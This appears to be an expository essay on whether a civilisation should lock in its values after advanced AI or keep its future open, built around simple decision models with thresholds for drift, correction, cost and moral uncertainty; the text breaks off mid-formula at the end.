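# Locking in Values Early or Leaving the Future Open: Simple Decision Models and Their Thresholds

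## What does it mean to lock in values, and what is the alternative?

Value lock-in is an event after which the values guiding a civilisation are very unlikely to move outside a much narrower range of possibilities. The idea belongs to the study of advanced AI and to longtermism, the part of ethics concerned with how present choices affect the very distant future. The alternative is an open future, in which guiding values can still change, for better or worse. A civilisation that could lock in its values permanently would have to decide whether to do so early. Doing so would protect good values from decay, but it would also make any mistakes in them permanent.

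*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes a case against always waiting to make lasting commitments. It describes a widely held view that people should first learn more and reflect on their values, but argues that some bargains are possible only while neither side knows how things will turn out, just as nobody can insure a house after lightning has struck it. Delay therefore has a downside even for people who trust reflection, and its size depends on quantities that can be specified in a simple model.

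### What counts as lock-in

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define a feature of the world as locked in at some date if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before that date and much less uncertain after it, with far fewer outcomes keeping a non-trivial probability. The probabilities are those of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations and still treats things like the weather as random. Suppose this observer gives each of ten moral outlooks a 10% chance of guiding the world in a million years. Then a world government forms, and the observer now gives two of the outlooks 49% each and the other eight 2% between them. The world's values have locked in, even though nobody can say which of the two will prevail.

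Finnveden and his co-authors apply this definition to values and call the result global value lock-in. Powerful actors might end up adopting many different values before the lock-in, but afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller subset and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. The definition also covers a lock-in that ends after millions of years, provided it makes a substantial difference to how good the long-run future is.

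Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) describes lock-in as a condition in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. This leaves unclear for whom change must be impossible. An AI system built to dislike a certain change may be perfectly able to make it and still never do so. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid this problem by defining lock-in in terms of likelihood. They admit that their definition covers both a ruler who hastily freezes his current best guess and a society that has thought for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, though it remains willing to. That is tolerable for modelling purposes, because a model can capture the difference between the two in how likely the values are to be good.

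The term is often used more loosely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) applies it to values, principles or procedures so entrenched that they resist change. Its example is hypothetical AI systems trained in the 1960s, whose moral defects many people at the time would not have noticed. Enough effort might still reverse this kind of entrenchment.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill calls the definition by Finnveden and his co-authors the best he knows, but he finds the term "lock-in" awkward. It suggests a state that nobody can leave, whereas in the cases that worry him most, the people in power could change course but won't. Defining lock-in as a persistent state would also miss some cases. A society might settle into a permanent cycle of boom and bust, which would narrow its range of futures even though its state kept changing. Or one country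 might become dominant after the arrival of superintelligence and then change its form of government many times, but which country it was could still matter enormously in the very long run. MacAskill therefore prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". An effect has this property if it could easily have failed to occur, can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and changes how good one should expect the far future to be. Lock-in is then a high degree of persistent path-dependence, with no sharp line marking where it starts. A small model simplifies this by treating lock-in as an all-or-nothing change that a civilisation makes in a particular year.

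### Why anyone thinks it is possible

Rulers have wanted their regimes to last forever before, but Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. Leaders die, heirs disagree with them, foreign armies invade, and soldiers and officials lose faith. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that a regime could secure permanent loyalty much more easily from AI supporters than from human ones.

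Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make a larger claim about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that AGI would make it technologically feasible to preserve a detailed specification of almost any values without loss, and to build institutions that would very probably pursue those values competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They claim only that this could be done, and mostly leave aside how likely anyone is to do it.

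MacAskill gives the example of a single dominant power, perhaps a country or a world government, that wants a certain constitution to hold indefinitely. It first trains an AGI to understand the constitution and have enforcing it as its goal. It then gives the AGI the means to enforce it, for instance by designing every military and police robot to obey the constitution and refer disputes to the AGI. It stores copies of the AGI in many places so that no local accident can destroy them all. Because working systems have to keep learning and may change as they learn, it also regularly reloads the original AGI to check that its successors still have the goals they started with. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton whenever the Supreme Court is unsure what the American constitution means.

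The storage part of the argument is strong. If an institution keeps many copies of the same data and uses the majority version, the chance that random damage corrupts the record falls exponentially with the number of copies. But a perfect record does not guarantee that a mind will keep acting on it in the same way. The economist Robin Hanson made a related objection in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), his review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. He observed that firms, cities and nations are more or less immortal, yet their values often change greatly, and that software rots even though it never ages.

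One weakness of Hanson's examples is that no firm can bring back its founder, unchanged, to audit the current board. The reloading step is designed to do this. But a judge revived after ten thousand years would have to learn a great deal about the new world before ruling on anything, and that learning could change its values. Finnveden and his co-authors acknowledge that they cannot identify and exclude every source of drift. Their last resort is an institution that refuses to investigate troublesome ideas or, in the extreme, halts all technological and social change. They are especially confident about stability for millions of years on Earth because it is compatible with complete stagnation. They also think stability for trillions of years is more likely than not to be feasible, setting aside encounters with alien civilisations. But if an institution makes its values safest by refusing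 to investigate ideas, it also gives up the inquiry that might have corrected those values.

### The open alternative

Writers who favour an open future usually have a well-organised version in mind. MacAskill describes one in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). A viatopia is a society that is on track for a near-best future but has not settled what that future looks like. It keeps a wide range of options available, runs a low risk of catastrophe, and arranges its debates so that better arguments tend to win. It might take the form of the "long reflection", an earlier proposal by Ord and MacAskill for a stable period in which people are safe from calamity and work out what a flourishing society would be before doing anything irreversible.

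Hanson doubts that deliberation has done much to change values so far, and so doubts that it will later. He also thinks that a central power strong enough to protect a long reflection would be strong enough to freeze everyone's values, intentionally or not. Even if he is too pessimistic, leaving values open to change does not guarantee that they will improve, and they could get worse.

An open future may not stay open. If a society has some fixed chance each year of falling into a stable state, it almost surely will eventually, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note. For illustration, if that chance is one in a thousand, the probability that the future is still open falls below 50% after about 700 years. The simplest models leave out this possibility, so in them an open future stays open.

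The contrast between locked and open also depends on what a civilisation fixes. It might fix content, meaning particular values such as a religious doctrine or a theory of what makes a life go well, or it might fix a procedure for revising values and leave the results to whoever follows it. Finnveden and his co-authors think it plausibly good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting and moral reflection. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, a written summary of an interview, MacAskill compares this to the American Constitutional Convention, which he reads as having fixed a deliberative process with room for experiment. Locking in content prevents both decay and correction, while a procedural lock would try to prevent decay and still allow correction. Whether such a mixed arrangement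 can beat both pure options is a separate question. In the basic comparison, "locking in" means locking in content.

### A scale for how good a future is

To weigh these options, we need numbers for how good whole futures are. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) assign 0 to extinction with no morally valuable successor, and negative numbers to futures worse than extinction. They assign 1 to the best feasible future, which they define as the 99.99th percentile of possibilities, meaning that the chance of doing at least as well is about one in ten thousand. They call a future near-best if it reaches at least 0.9.

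On a scale where extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1, the value a person gives to any future in between can be found from her choices between gambles. One such future is what Moorhouse and MacAskill call common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion people live free and wonderfully happy lives on Earth or beyond it. If she prefers the certainty of that future to a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction, common-sense utopia is worth more than 0.5 to her. If she is indifferent between common-sense utopia and a gamble with an 80% chance of the best feasible future and a 20% chance of extinction, it is worth 0.8 to her. Someone else might be indifferent at a far lower probability.

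Measured this way, the value of an uncertain prospect is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A 40% chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, is worth 0.4. The method relies on John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms for expected utility theory. Any two prospects must be comparable, and the comparisons must not be circular. Two further axioms govern how preferences respond to changes in the odds and to mixing the same third prospect into both options. Some moral views violate these axioms, for instance by holding that certain futures are incomparable, and the method does not apply to those views.

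### Four quantities and two cases

The first quantity is p, the credence that the values available for lock-in now are near-optimal. Values are near-optimal if they would yield a near-best future, worth at least 0.9, if people acted on them. The models round this up to 1, which overstates the value of lock-in by at most 0.04 when p is 0.4.

The drift rate, δ, is the chance per year that a civilisation with near-optimal values loses them. This can happen without malice, for example because a new generation cares about other things or a rival culture with worse values grows faster. The correction rate, c, is the chance per year that a civilisation with mistaken values comes to hold near-optimal ones, by argument or by luck. Locking in the content of a civilisation's values sets both rates to zero.

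Curvature, the fourth quantity, describes how quickly the value added by extra good outcomes declines. Suppose a civilisation uses half of all available resources well and wastes the rest. On a scale where using everything well is worth 1, that future is worth 0.5 if value grows in proportion to the share of resources used well, and about 0.71 if value grows with the square root of that share. In the square-root case, the certainty of using half the resources well is better than an even chance of using all or none of them well. Philosophers disagree about which is closer to the truth. Linear views are at one end of the range, and bounded views, on which value has an upper limit, are further along.

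The running example keeps p at 0.4 and uses two sets of yearly rates. All of these figures are invented for illustration.

| | Drift-heavy case | Learning-heavy case |
|---|---|---|
| Drift rate δ | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Correction rate c | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Average time before near-optimal values are lost | 50 years | 200 years |
| Average time before mistaken values are corrected | 100 years | 50 years |
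| Chance that near-optimal values last a century unbroken | 13% | 61% |

The average times are one divided by the yearly rate. The last row raises the yearly chance of keeping the values, 0.98 in the first case and 0.995 in the second, to the 100th power. Both calculations make the strong assumption that the rates never change and that the past has no influence beyond the values a civilisation holds now. MacAskill likens history to a roulette wheel, which is highly unpredictable while it spins but certain to settle. If he is right, the amount that values changed in past centuries is a poor guide to how much they will drift in later ones.

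A model like this can show which premise decides the answer. Two people may agree that there is a 40% chance that today's values are right, yet one may want to lock them in while the other wants to wait. If the model shows that they disagree because they assume different correction rates, they can focus on whether civilisations learn rather than on whether present values are good. The model does not provide the correction rate, so they have to estimate it from history, moral philosophy and a guess about institutions that do not exist yet, and the reliability of the result depends on how accurate that guess is.

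## How likely must the chosen values be right?

The simplest model leaves out time. A civilisation chooses once between locking in its current values and leaving the future open. If it locks them in, there is a probability p that they are near-optimal, in which case the future is worth 1. If they are mistaken, the future is worth a fallback value L. An open future reaches near-optimal values with probability q and is then also worth 1. Otherwise it is worth M. The probability q includes the effects of any decay and learning that might happen along the way.

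### The one-shot threshold

On average, lock-in is worth p + (1 − p)L and the open future is worth q + (1 − q)M. Lock-in is therefore better when

p + (1 − p)L > q + (1 − q)M.

Moving L to the right-hand side leaves p(1 − L) on the left. Since a mistaken lock-in is worth less than 1, the factor 1 − L is positive, and dividing by it gives the threshold:

p > (q + (1 − q)M − L) / (1 − L).

If q = 0.3, L = 0.2 and M = 0.1, the open future is worth 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, so lock-in is better when p exceeds (0.37 − 0.2) / 0.8, or about 0.21. At the running example's p of 0.4, lock-in is worth 0.52, well above 0.37. Someone who thinks her values are probably wrong can therefore have good reason to fix them forever, because she thinks that an open future will probably fail too and that its failures will be worse than locking in the wrong values.

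If both kinds of failure are equally bad, so that L = M, their shared value cancels out and the formula reduces to p > q, which puts the threshold at 0.3. This holds whether failure is worth nothing (L = M = 0) or any other amount below 1. Locking in is then better only if today's values are more likely to be right than the ones an open future would arrive at. A person should therefore lock in even at p = 0.1 if q is 0.05, but wait at p = 0.9 if q is 0.95.

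The threshold moves a long way when a mistaken lock-in is worse than extinction, as it might be if the fixed values approve of cruelty on a vast scale. To illustrate how far moral views can differ, Moorhouse and MacAskill put the worst feasible future at −1 on two views and at −10,000 on a third, which sets a limit to how good things can get but none to how bad. Keeping q at 0.3 and M at 0.1 gives these thresholds:

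| Value of a mistaken lock-in (L) | p must exceed | Largest tolerable chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2125 | 78.75% |
| 0 | 0.37 | 63% |
| −1 | 0.685 | 31.5% |
| −10,000 | 0.99994 | 0.006% |

The last row assumes that every mistaken lock-in leads to the worst feasible future, which is implausible. L is an average over all the ways the chosen values could be wrong. If one mistaken lock-in in a thousand is worth −10,000 and the rest are worth 0.2, L is about −9.8 and the threshold is 0.94. A small chance of the worst outcome therefore rules out lock-in for almost everyone, provided that the open future carries no such chance. If one failed open future in a thousand is also worth −10,000 and the rest are worth 0.1, the threshold falls back to about 0.29. The risk of a terrible lock-in is a reason to keep the future open only if locking in makes a terrible future more likely.

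### How narrow the target is

To be near-optimal, values have to deliver at least 90% of what the best feasible future would. Moorhouse and MacAskill use a toy model to show how demanding this could be. In the model, a future's value is the product of its scores on N features, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, and each score is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Each score averages 0.5, so the product averages 0.5 to the power N. With five features, the average future is worth about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48. A single very low score makes the product low even when the other scores are high. For example, scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 have an average of 0.78 but a product of 0.021.

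The model uses the 99.9th percentile as the best feasible future, although Moorhouse and MacAskill define it elsewhere as the 99.99th. Using the 99.99th percentile raises the best feasible future's score to about 0.64. A near-best future would then have to score at least 0.58, which happens in about one in 3,800 draws.

Multiplication is a strong assumption, since it means that no amount of happiness can make up for a lack of freedom. If instead a future is worth the average of its five features, the best feasible future scores about 0.92, and near-best futures are still rare, at about one in 240. But ordinary futures are now worth, on average, more than half of the best feasible value, compared with about a twentieth under multiplication. Someone who rejects the multiplicative model should therefore raise her estimates of L and M a great deal, but she need not become confident that anyone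 will achieve a near-best future.

All these odds apply to a civilisation that picks its future blindly. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. It also reports that MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it might be, then at close to 10%, and most recently at 5–10%. If an open future were worth 0.075, the midpoint of that range, and a mistaken lock-in were worth nothing, locking in would be better whenever p exceeded 0.075. But MacAskill's estimate is only a rough guide to the value of an open future, because it covers every way the future might go, including early lock-in. Present people should also not expect to choose the right values easily if future people, with far more knowledge, are likely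 to fail.

### Five questions at 80% each

Fixing values now would mean settling questions that most people have never considered. Moorhouse and MacAskill list many, including the treatment of digital minds, the size of future populations, the nature of wellbeing, the division of resources in space, and how much suffering to accept for the sake of other goods.

On several of these questions, a civilisation could go badly wrong in either direction. If people own digital minds as they own software, an enormous number of beings may have much worse lives than they could have had. If digital minds get full voting rights, they may soon outnumber humans and take over most decisions, which someone who cares especially about human values could count as the loss of nearly everything. Theories of wellbeing mostly agree today, because health and money help people whether what matters is pleasure, getting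 what one wants, or goods such as knowledge and friendship. But the theories have very different implications for which minds to create, once a civilisation can design new kinds. Creating beings in permanent bliss who know nothing and have no friends would be a triumph if only pleasure matters, but a near-total waste if what matters is knowledge and friendship.

Suppose there are five such questions, a mistake on any one of them would lose more than a tenth of the best feasible value, and today's answer to each has an independent 80% chance of being right. Then p is 0.8^5, or about 0.33. For p to reach 0.4, each answer would need about an 83% chance of being right. With ten questions at 80%, p falls to about 0.11.

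The value of p depends on how errors in the five answers are related. If all five answers come from a single good method of moral inquiry, they may all be right or all be wrong, and p could be as high as 0.8. If no two answers can be wrong at once, p could be as low as zero, because the five separate 20% chances of error add up to 100%.

A p of 0.33 is still above the threshold of 0.21 in the first worked case, and just above 0.3. But people in an open future face the same five questions, and small improvements on each one compound. If they had an 85% chance of getting each question right, q would be 0.44, and at 90% it would be 0.59. When the two kinds of failure are equally bad, raising the chance per question from 80% to 85% is enough to make locking in the worse choice.

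The same reasoning applies to people who think a mostly great future is easy to reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe an "easygoing liberalism" on which abundance and personal freedom are enough for such a future. If that is right, p may be high, but q should be high as well, since later generations would also find it easy to get there.

### How often people have been wrong

The 80% figure is invented, and history suggests that it might be too high. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that present-day Western societies are probably committing some grave, large-scale wrong without knowing it. Nearly every earlier society did so. The Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice, yet they crucified people and kept slaves. Hundreds of generations have believed that their values were right, and Williams sees no good reason to think that the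 present one is the exception. He adds that a generation without moral blind spots would probably have been raised by one with very few, whereas his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

This argument does not depend on present values being right, so it does not take for granted the values it is meant to cast doubt on. Past societies contradicted one another and the present one, so most of them must have been wrong about something important, no matter which society was right.

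Williams also argues from the number of ways a society can go wrong. If a person is 95% confident on each of 15 independent matters, such as abortion, imprisonment and world poverty, she should be only about 46% confident that her society is making no catastrophic mistake on any of them. He thinks these figures are too optimistic, because the full list is longer and because many of the errors exclude one another. For example, a society might punish criminals too harshly or too leniently, and avoiding one error brings it closer to the other. A society could also avoid every error on his list and still fall well short of near-optimal values. On the other hand, a wrong that would count as a catastrophe in today's world might affect only a small part of a very large future.

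Moorhouse and MacAskill make a related point by going through existing moral views and asking what each would say about the world today:

| Moral view | What the present world gets badly wrong |
|---|---|
| Most religious views | Most people follow the wrong faith, or none |
| Conservative morality | Sex before marriage is common, and marriage and birth rates are falling in most countries |
| Pro-life ethics | More than 70 million abortions take place each year, over 100 times the number of homicides |
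| Cosmopolitan ethics | Millions of children die each year from easily preventable diseases, and immigration laws keep the world poorer |
| Environmentalism | People are changing the climate and destroying species and ecosystems |
| Communism and some forms of socialism | Capitalism, extreme inequality and worker alienation prevail |

Someone who holds any of these views need only believe that the world is losing a significant part of its potential value, not that it is worse than extinction or even getting worse.

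Some rows of the table are stronger evidence about p than others, because a lock-in fixes values and the table is partly about conduct. Almost everyone agrees that children should not die of preventable diseases, and the deaths continue because people do too little about it. Locking in the values people profess might even help. Abortion is a harder case because the two sides disagree about what is right. Whichever answer a civilisation locked in, it would make a catastrophe permanent if the other side turned out to be correct.

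*Convergence and Compromise* gives several reasons for caution about raising p because of moral progress, such as the widespread rejection of slavery and acceptance of equal rights for women. People today got their values from the history they are judging, so that history would naturally look like progress to them. If Germany had won the Second World War, modern values might be much more authoritarian, and people might now see that as progress. Some changes also look like regress, such as factory farming, which did not exist in 1900 and now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year. Where progress was real, it often came about because the victims organised and protested. Chickens and people who do not yet exist cannot do this, and someone could design digital minds that never complain. Progress on wrongs that victims could contest is therefore weak evidence about the questions that a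 lock-in would have to settle.

### Five confident factions

A credence of 0.4 in one's own values is modest for one person, but it may be too high if every rival holds it. Suppose that five factions have values so different that at most one of them can be near-optimal, and that each faction is 40% sure of its own. Their credences add up to 200%, but their chances of being right can add up to at most 100%, an average of 20% each.

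With L = M = 0 and q = 0.3, each faction compares its own estimate of 0.4 with 0.3 and concludes that it should lock in its values. An outsider who cannot tell the factions apart gives each of them at most a 0.2 chance of being right, and so prefers an open future to a lock-in by any of them. All five might race to lock in their values, though the outsider would advise each of them against it. They would be applying the formula correctly, but to mistaken estimates of p.

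The 20% limit applies to the average, so one faction may have better evidence than the rest. If its 40% is justified, the other four can average at most 15%, even though they feel just as sure. To claim this exception, a faction needs evidence that its rivals could not cite equally well for themselves, and the strength of its conviction does not qualify.

The first faction to lock in its values is also likely to have overestimated p, because more confident groups act more readily. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson says he thinks a great many people want central control over cultural competition because they believe they already know the best values and fear that these would lose an open contest. He credits MacAskill with being less confident that currently popular values are the best.

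### Whose values set the standard?

So far p has been the chance that present values meet some standard, but people disagree about the standard. An economist's summary of a master's thesis, *a model of value drift*, observes that a change of values can be a growth in wisdom or an erosion of what people now hold dear. The same change could be either, depending on whose values are used to judge it.

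According to the simplest kind of subjectivism, one outcome is morally better than another, for a given person, if and only if she prefers it. Her present values are then the standard, so they cannot be mistaken, p is 1 by definition, and any change in them can only be a loss. Thomas Hobbes held something close to this in *Leviathan* (1651), where "good" is the name a person gives to whatever he desires. The best argument for this view is that a moral standard has to matter to the person it is applied to. If someone cares about animals, it is hard to see why she should be glad that her distant successors will care only about art, however long they have thought about it. Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, draws the practical consequence that agents who judge actions by their results have a strong incentive to keep their goals from drifting.

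Tomasik allows a large exception for changes that an agent's current goals approve of. Many people want to find out if they are wrong about something important. If that wish is one of their current values, locking in everything else they believe would go against it.

London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, show formally how people can gain by rethinking their values, even when they judge the gain by their present ones. In their opening example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange and see only two options, dividing it or fighting over it. On reflection they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so both can get what they want. More generally, an agent refines an option by distinguishing different ways of carrying it out. Under a "refinement reflection principle", her current valuation of the option must equal the valuation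 she expects to have after thinking it over. Suppose she values an option at 0.5 and expects to discover that one of two equally likely ways of carrying it out is worth 0.8 and the other 0.2, but does not yet know which. The average is still 0.5, but once she knows which way is better, she can choose it and get 0.8. London and Mohseni prove that, under broad conditions, refining one's values before acting has strictly positive expected utility.

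This undermines the claim that change can only be a loss, but it does not show that an open future is safe. The theorem concerns agents who work out more precisely what they are already committed to. An agent who expects deliberation to corrupt her, or merely to change her, does not satisfy the reflection principle, so the theorem gives her no reason to welcome the change.

Other philosophers take the standard to be what people would value after ideal reflection. Lewis (2009), in *Dispositional theories of value*, proposes that our values are whatever we would tend to value if conditions were ideal. This view is attractive because it explains how people can be wrong about their own values without assuming that moral facts exist independently of anyone's mind. Someone who stops eating fish because she has learned that they feel pain usually thinks she was wrong before, not just that her tastes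 have changed. On Lewis's account she may well be right, and p is an open question, because nobody has yet reflected under ideal conditions. But Lewis also asks which conditions are ideal and who "we" are, and which values count as right depends heavily on the answers.

A moral realist holds that there are facts about value that do not depend on what anyone thinks. Williams argues for this with the case of a sincere Nazi who believes that he is improving the human condition. Williams thinks the Nazi's sincerity may reduce the punishment he deserves, but his life was still a moral disaster. If present values were the standard, the Nazi's p would have been 1. Lewis's account does better, because many Nazis relied on factual errors, such as belief in a Jewish conspiracy, that reflection would remove. Williams also imagines a man whose mistake is purely moral: he thinks that genocide is the just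 punishment for rejecting Jesus. If he still believed this after perfect reflection, an account that lets each person's own reflection set his standard would have to accept his values as right for him, while a realist would not.

Many philosophers have defended the claim that moral realism is false if some moral disagreements would persist among people who were rational, open to new evidence and fully informed about the non-moral facts. Hassan calls this the Convergence Thesis in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*. Realists can reply that nobody has ever observed such people, so the disagreements we know about might not persist among them.

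Even if moral realism is false, p can be below 1. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, notes that where a realist speaks of the correct moral view, an antirealist can usually substitute the preferences he would have after some ideal process of reflection. Present values can differ from those preferences, so p is automatically 1 only for someone who takes her current, unreflective preferences as final. Williams therefore concedes too much when he offers non-realism as an example of a systematic reason why moral catastrophes are impossible, which would let a person escape his argument about catastrophic error.

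The choice of standard also affects q. Forethought thinks that if realism is true, the correct view would probably strike most people as weird and even alien. This lowers p, because the values people now like are unlikely to be the right ones. It also limits q, because later generations might discover the truth and not care, much as people today accept that they ought to give more to charity and then don't. If the standard is each person's own reflection, different people may never converge. Even two classical utilitarians would converge only if they agreed on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently, and Forethought sees no reason why separate reflection should lead to the same answers. A person who accepts this should expect a future shaped by others to score badly by her own standard, so her q is low and her case for locking in her values while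 she can is stronger.

On this view, if each of the five factions has its own standard, all five could be right about what they would each value on reflection, so the 20% limit on their average credence no longer applies. But because their values are incompatible, a lock-in by any one faction would still give a near-optimal future to at most one of the five.

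## When does drift favour locking in?

The one-shot comparison uses a single number, q, to summarise everything that happens to values in an open future. That number depends on drift and correction, and it changes over time. Suppose that each year under near-optimal values adds the same amount of value, each year under mistaken values adds none, and there is a constant yearly chance r that the future ends for reasons unrelated to the choice. Someone who simply cares less about later years can treat r as her discount rate, since the mathematics is the same.

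A future that keeps near-optimal values until it ends has a value of 1, so locking in is worth p. Most examples set r at 0.01, so the future lasts a hundred years on average. That is very short for a civilisation that might survive for millions of years, but it keeps the figures easy to follow, and smaller values of r are used where they affect the results.

### Drift as a discount rate

If a civilisation can lose good values but never regain them, the chance that it still has them after t years is p·e^(−δt). The chance that the future has not ended by then is e^(−rt). The product is p·e^(−(r + δ)t), so drift has the same effect as raising the discount rate from r to r + δ. The same calculation applies to philanthropists who save money to give away later. One who would otherwise discount at 3% a year should discount at 5% if she sees a 2% yearly chance that her heirs will spend the fund on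 something worthless.

Adding up all the years, on the scale where a future that never drifts is worth 1, gives

value of the open future = p·r / (r + δ).

With p at 0.4 and r at 0.01, the open future is worth 0.13 at the drift-heavy rate of 0.02 and 0.27 at the learning-heavy rate of 0.005. Locking in is worth 0.4 in both cases. Drift does more harm when the future is longer. If r is 0.0001, the open future at the drift-heavy rate is worth only 0.002.

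Because r/(r + δ) is less than 1 whenever there is drift, locking in scores higher at every positive p. Someone who gives her values a 1% chance of being near-optimal compares 0.01 with 0.0033 and concludes that she should lock them in forever, even though she is 99% sure they are not near-optimal.

This argument is incomplete because the model leaves out the chance to correct mistaken values, which is the main reason to keep the future open. In the model, mistaken values are just as permanent in an open future as after a lock-in, so locking them in does no further harm.

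### Adding correction

Let g(t) be the chance that an open future has near-optimal values after t years. A civilisation can have them a moment later in two ways: it had them already and did not lose them, or it had mistaken values and corrected them. Over a short interval dt,

g(t + dt) = g(t)·(1 − δ·dt) + (1 − g(t))·c·dt.

Subtracting g(t) from both sides and dividing by dt gives the speed at which the chance changes:

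dg/dt = c − (δ + c)·g.

The chance stops changing when the right-hand side is zero, which happens when g equals c/(c + δ). This is the long-run share π*, the fraction of time that an open future spends with near-optimal values. The distance between g and π* starts at p − π* and shrinks at the rate δ + c, so

g(t) = π* + (p − π*)·e^(−(δ + c)t).

The chance of having good values therefore begins at p and moves towards π* without ever crossing it. Locking in holds the chance at p. If p is above π*, an open future does worse than that in every later year, and if p is below π*, it does better in every later year. Lock-in wins exactly when

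p > c / (c + δ).

The condition is equivalent to pδ > (1 − p)c, which means that the civilisation must be more likely to lose good values this year than to gain them.

In the drift-heavy case, the threshold is 0.01/0.03, or about 0.33, so a p of 0.4 favours lock-in. In the learning-heavy case, the threshold is 0.02/0.025, or 0.8, so the same p does not favour lock-in.

Discounting cannot reverse either verdict, because the better option is better in every year. Weighting each year by the chance that the future lasts that long gives

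value of the open future = π* + (p − π*)·r / (r + δ + c)

and the gain from locking in is (p − π*)·(δ + c)/(r + δ + c). Since the fraction is always positive, r affects the size of the gain but not its sign. With p at 0.4:

| Ending rate r | Open future, drift-heavy | Gain from lock-in | Open future, learning-heavy | Gain from lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.385 | 0.015 | 0.480 | −0.080 |
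| 0.01 | 0.350 | 0.050 | 0.686 | −0.286 |
| 0.001 | 0.335 | 0.065 | 0.785 | −0.385 |

An impatient person has less at stake because she mostly cares about the first few years, when the open future still has roughly the values it started with.

These formulas treat yearly chances as continuous rates. Tarsney (2019), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, converts a yearly chance *a* exactly to a rate of −ln(1 − *a*), so 0.02 becomes 0.0202. The difference is negligible here, and working year by year gives exactly the same threshold. The threshold also stays the same if mistaken years have some other constant value, as long as it is lower than that of a good year and does not depend on whether anyone has locked in. But the model assumes that the values of good years add up, so the calculation changes if later good years count for less because there have already been many.

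The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so π* does not change if drift and correction both become ten times faster. At p = 0.4, locking in is better if mistaken values last, on average, more than 1.5 times as long as good ones. Showing that values change quickly is therefore not enough to show that locking in is wise.

If values have drifted and improved at constant rates for many centuries, the chance p that a civilisation has near-optimal values today equals the threshold π*, and locking in neither gains nor loses anything. Someone who favours lock-in then needs a reason to think that present values are better than this process usually produces, while someone who favours openness needs a reason to think that they are worse, or that people will correct mistakes better in future than they did in the past. In the learning-heavy case, a civilisation that began with mistaken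 values would have a 0.4 chance of good ones after only 28 years and a 0.79 chance after two centuries. Anyone who combines those rates with a p of 0.4 must therefore think that correction at this speed began recently or has yet to begin.

### When change is blind

So far the two rates have been independent. Suppose instead that each year a civilisation has a chance u of picking its values afresh, with no regard to what is good, and that each pick has a chance b of being near-optimal. The civilisation then loses good values at the rate u(1 − b) and gains them at the rate ub. In the long run, the share of time it spends with good values is b, regardless of u. Locking in is therefore better if present values are more likely to be near-optimal than a random pick.

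That threshold could be very low. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's five-feature model, it would be about 0.03% if the features multiply and 0.4% if they are averaged. But someone who thinks all change is blind should consider that her own values may have come from blind change too. If earlier generations drew them in the same way, p equals b, and she has no reason to prefer them to the next draw.

Change can also have a direction that does not depend on what is good. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson distinguishes a takeover by one immortal power from a slower process in which many groups compete until the fittest values are the most common. In the second process, b is the chance that the values which spread best are also near-optimal. MacAskill sees little reason to expect them to be, since having more children or a faster-growing economy does not make a society morally superior.

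### What locking in costs

The basic model treats lock-in as free. It could be expensive, because a civilisation might have to give up new technology, pay for enforcement, or suppress arguments that would have been useful in other ways. Suppose it costs a fraction k of all value from then on. Locking in is now worth (1 − k)p, and setting this against the value of the open future gives

p > c / (δ + c − k(r + δ + c)).

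With k at 0.1 and r at 0.01, the drift-heavy threshold rises from 0.33 to about 0.385. Lock-in is still slightly better at a p of 0.4, and the two options become equal when k reaches 0.125. In the learning-heavy case, the same k of 0.1 raises the threshold from 0.8 to 0.93. Once k exceeds about 0.143 in that case, even someone who is certain that her values are right should not lock in, because drift is slow enough that she would lose less by accepting it.

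The ending rate, r, now affects whether locking in is the better choice, as well as how much is at stake. The losses from lock-in begin in the first year, whereas protection against drift becomes valuable only as drift accumulates. At k = 0.1, the drift-heavy threshold is 0.37 if r is 0.001 and 0.59 if r is 0.1.

The political form of a lock-in can reduce its value. In the Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill points out that a dictatorship would lose the gains from trade between people with different moral views. A single struggle for control can also reduce the value of lock-in. If an attempt to lock in values carried a one-off 12.5% risk of killing everyone, that risk would enter the formula in the same way as k and cancel lock-in's whole benefit in the drift-heavy case at p = 0.4.

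### Extinction while the future is open

A more common worry is that openness itself is dangerous. A world that leaves power dispersed may be unable to stop somebody from releasing an engineered plague. MacAskill notes that widespread surveillance, which rulers might introduce to protect their own position, could also reduce some dangers of this kind. Suppose that an open future carries an extra yearly extinction risk h, which lock-in removes completely. The open future now ends at the rate r + h, and its value is

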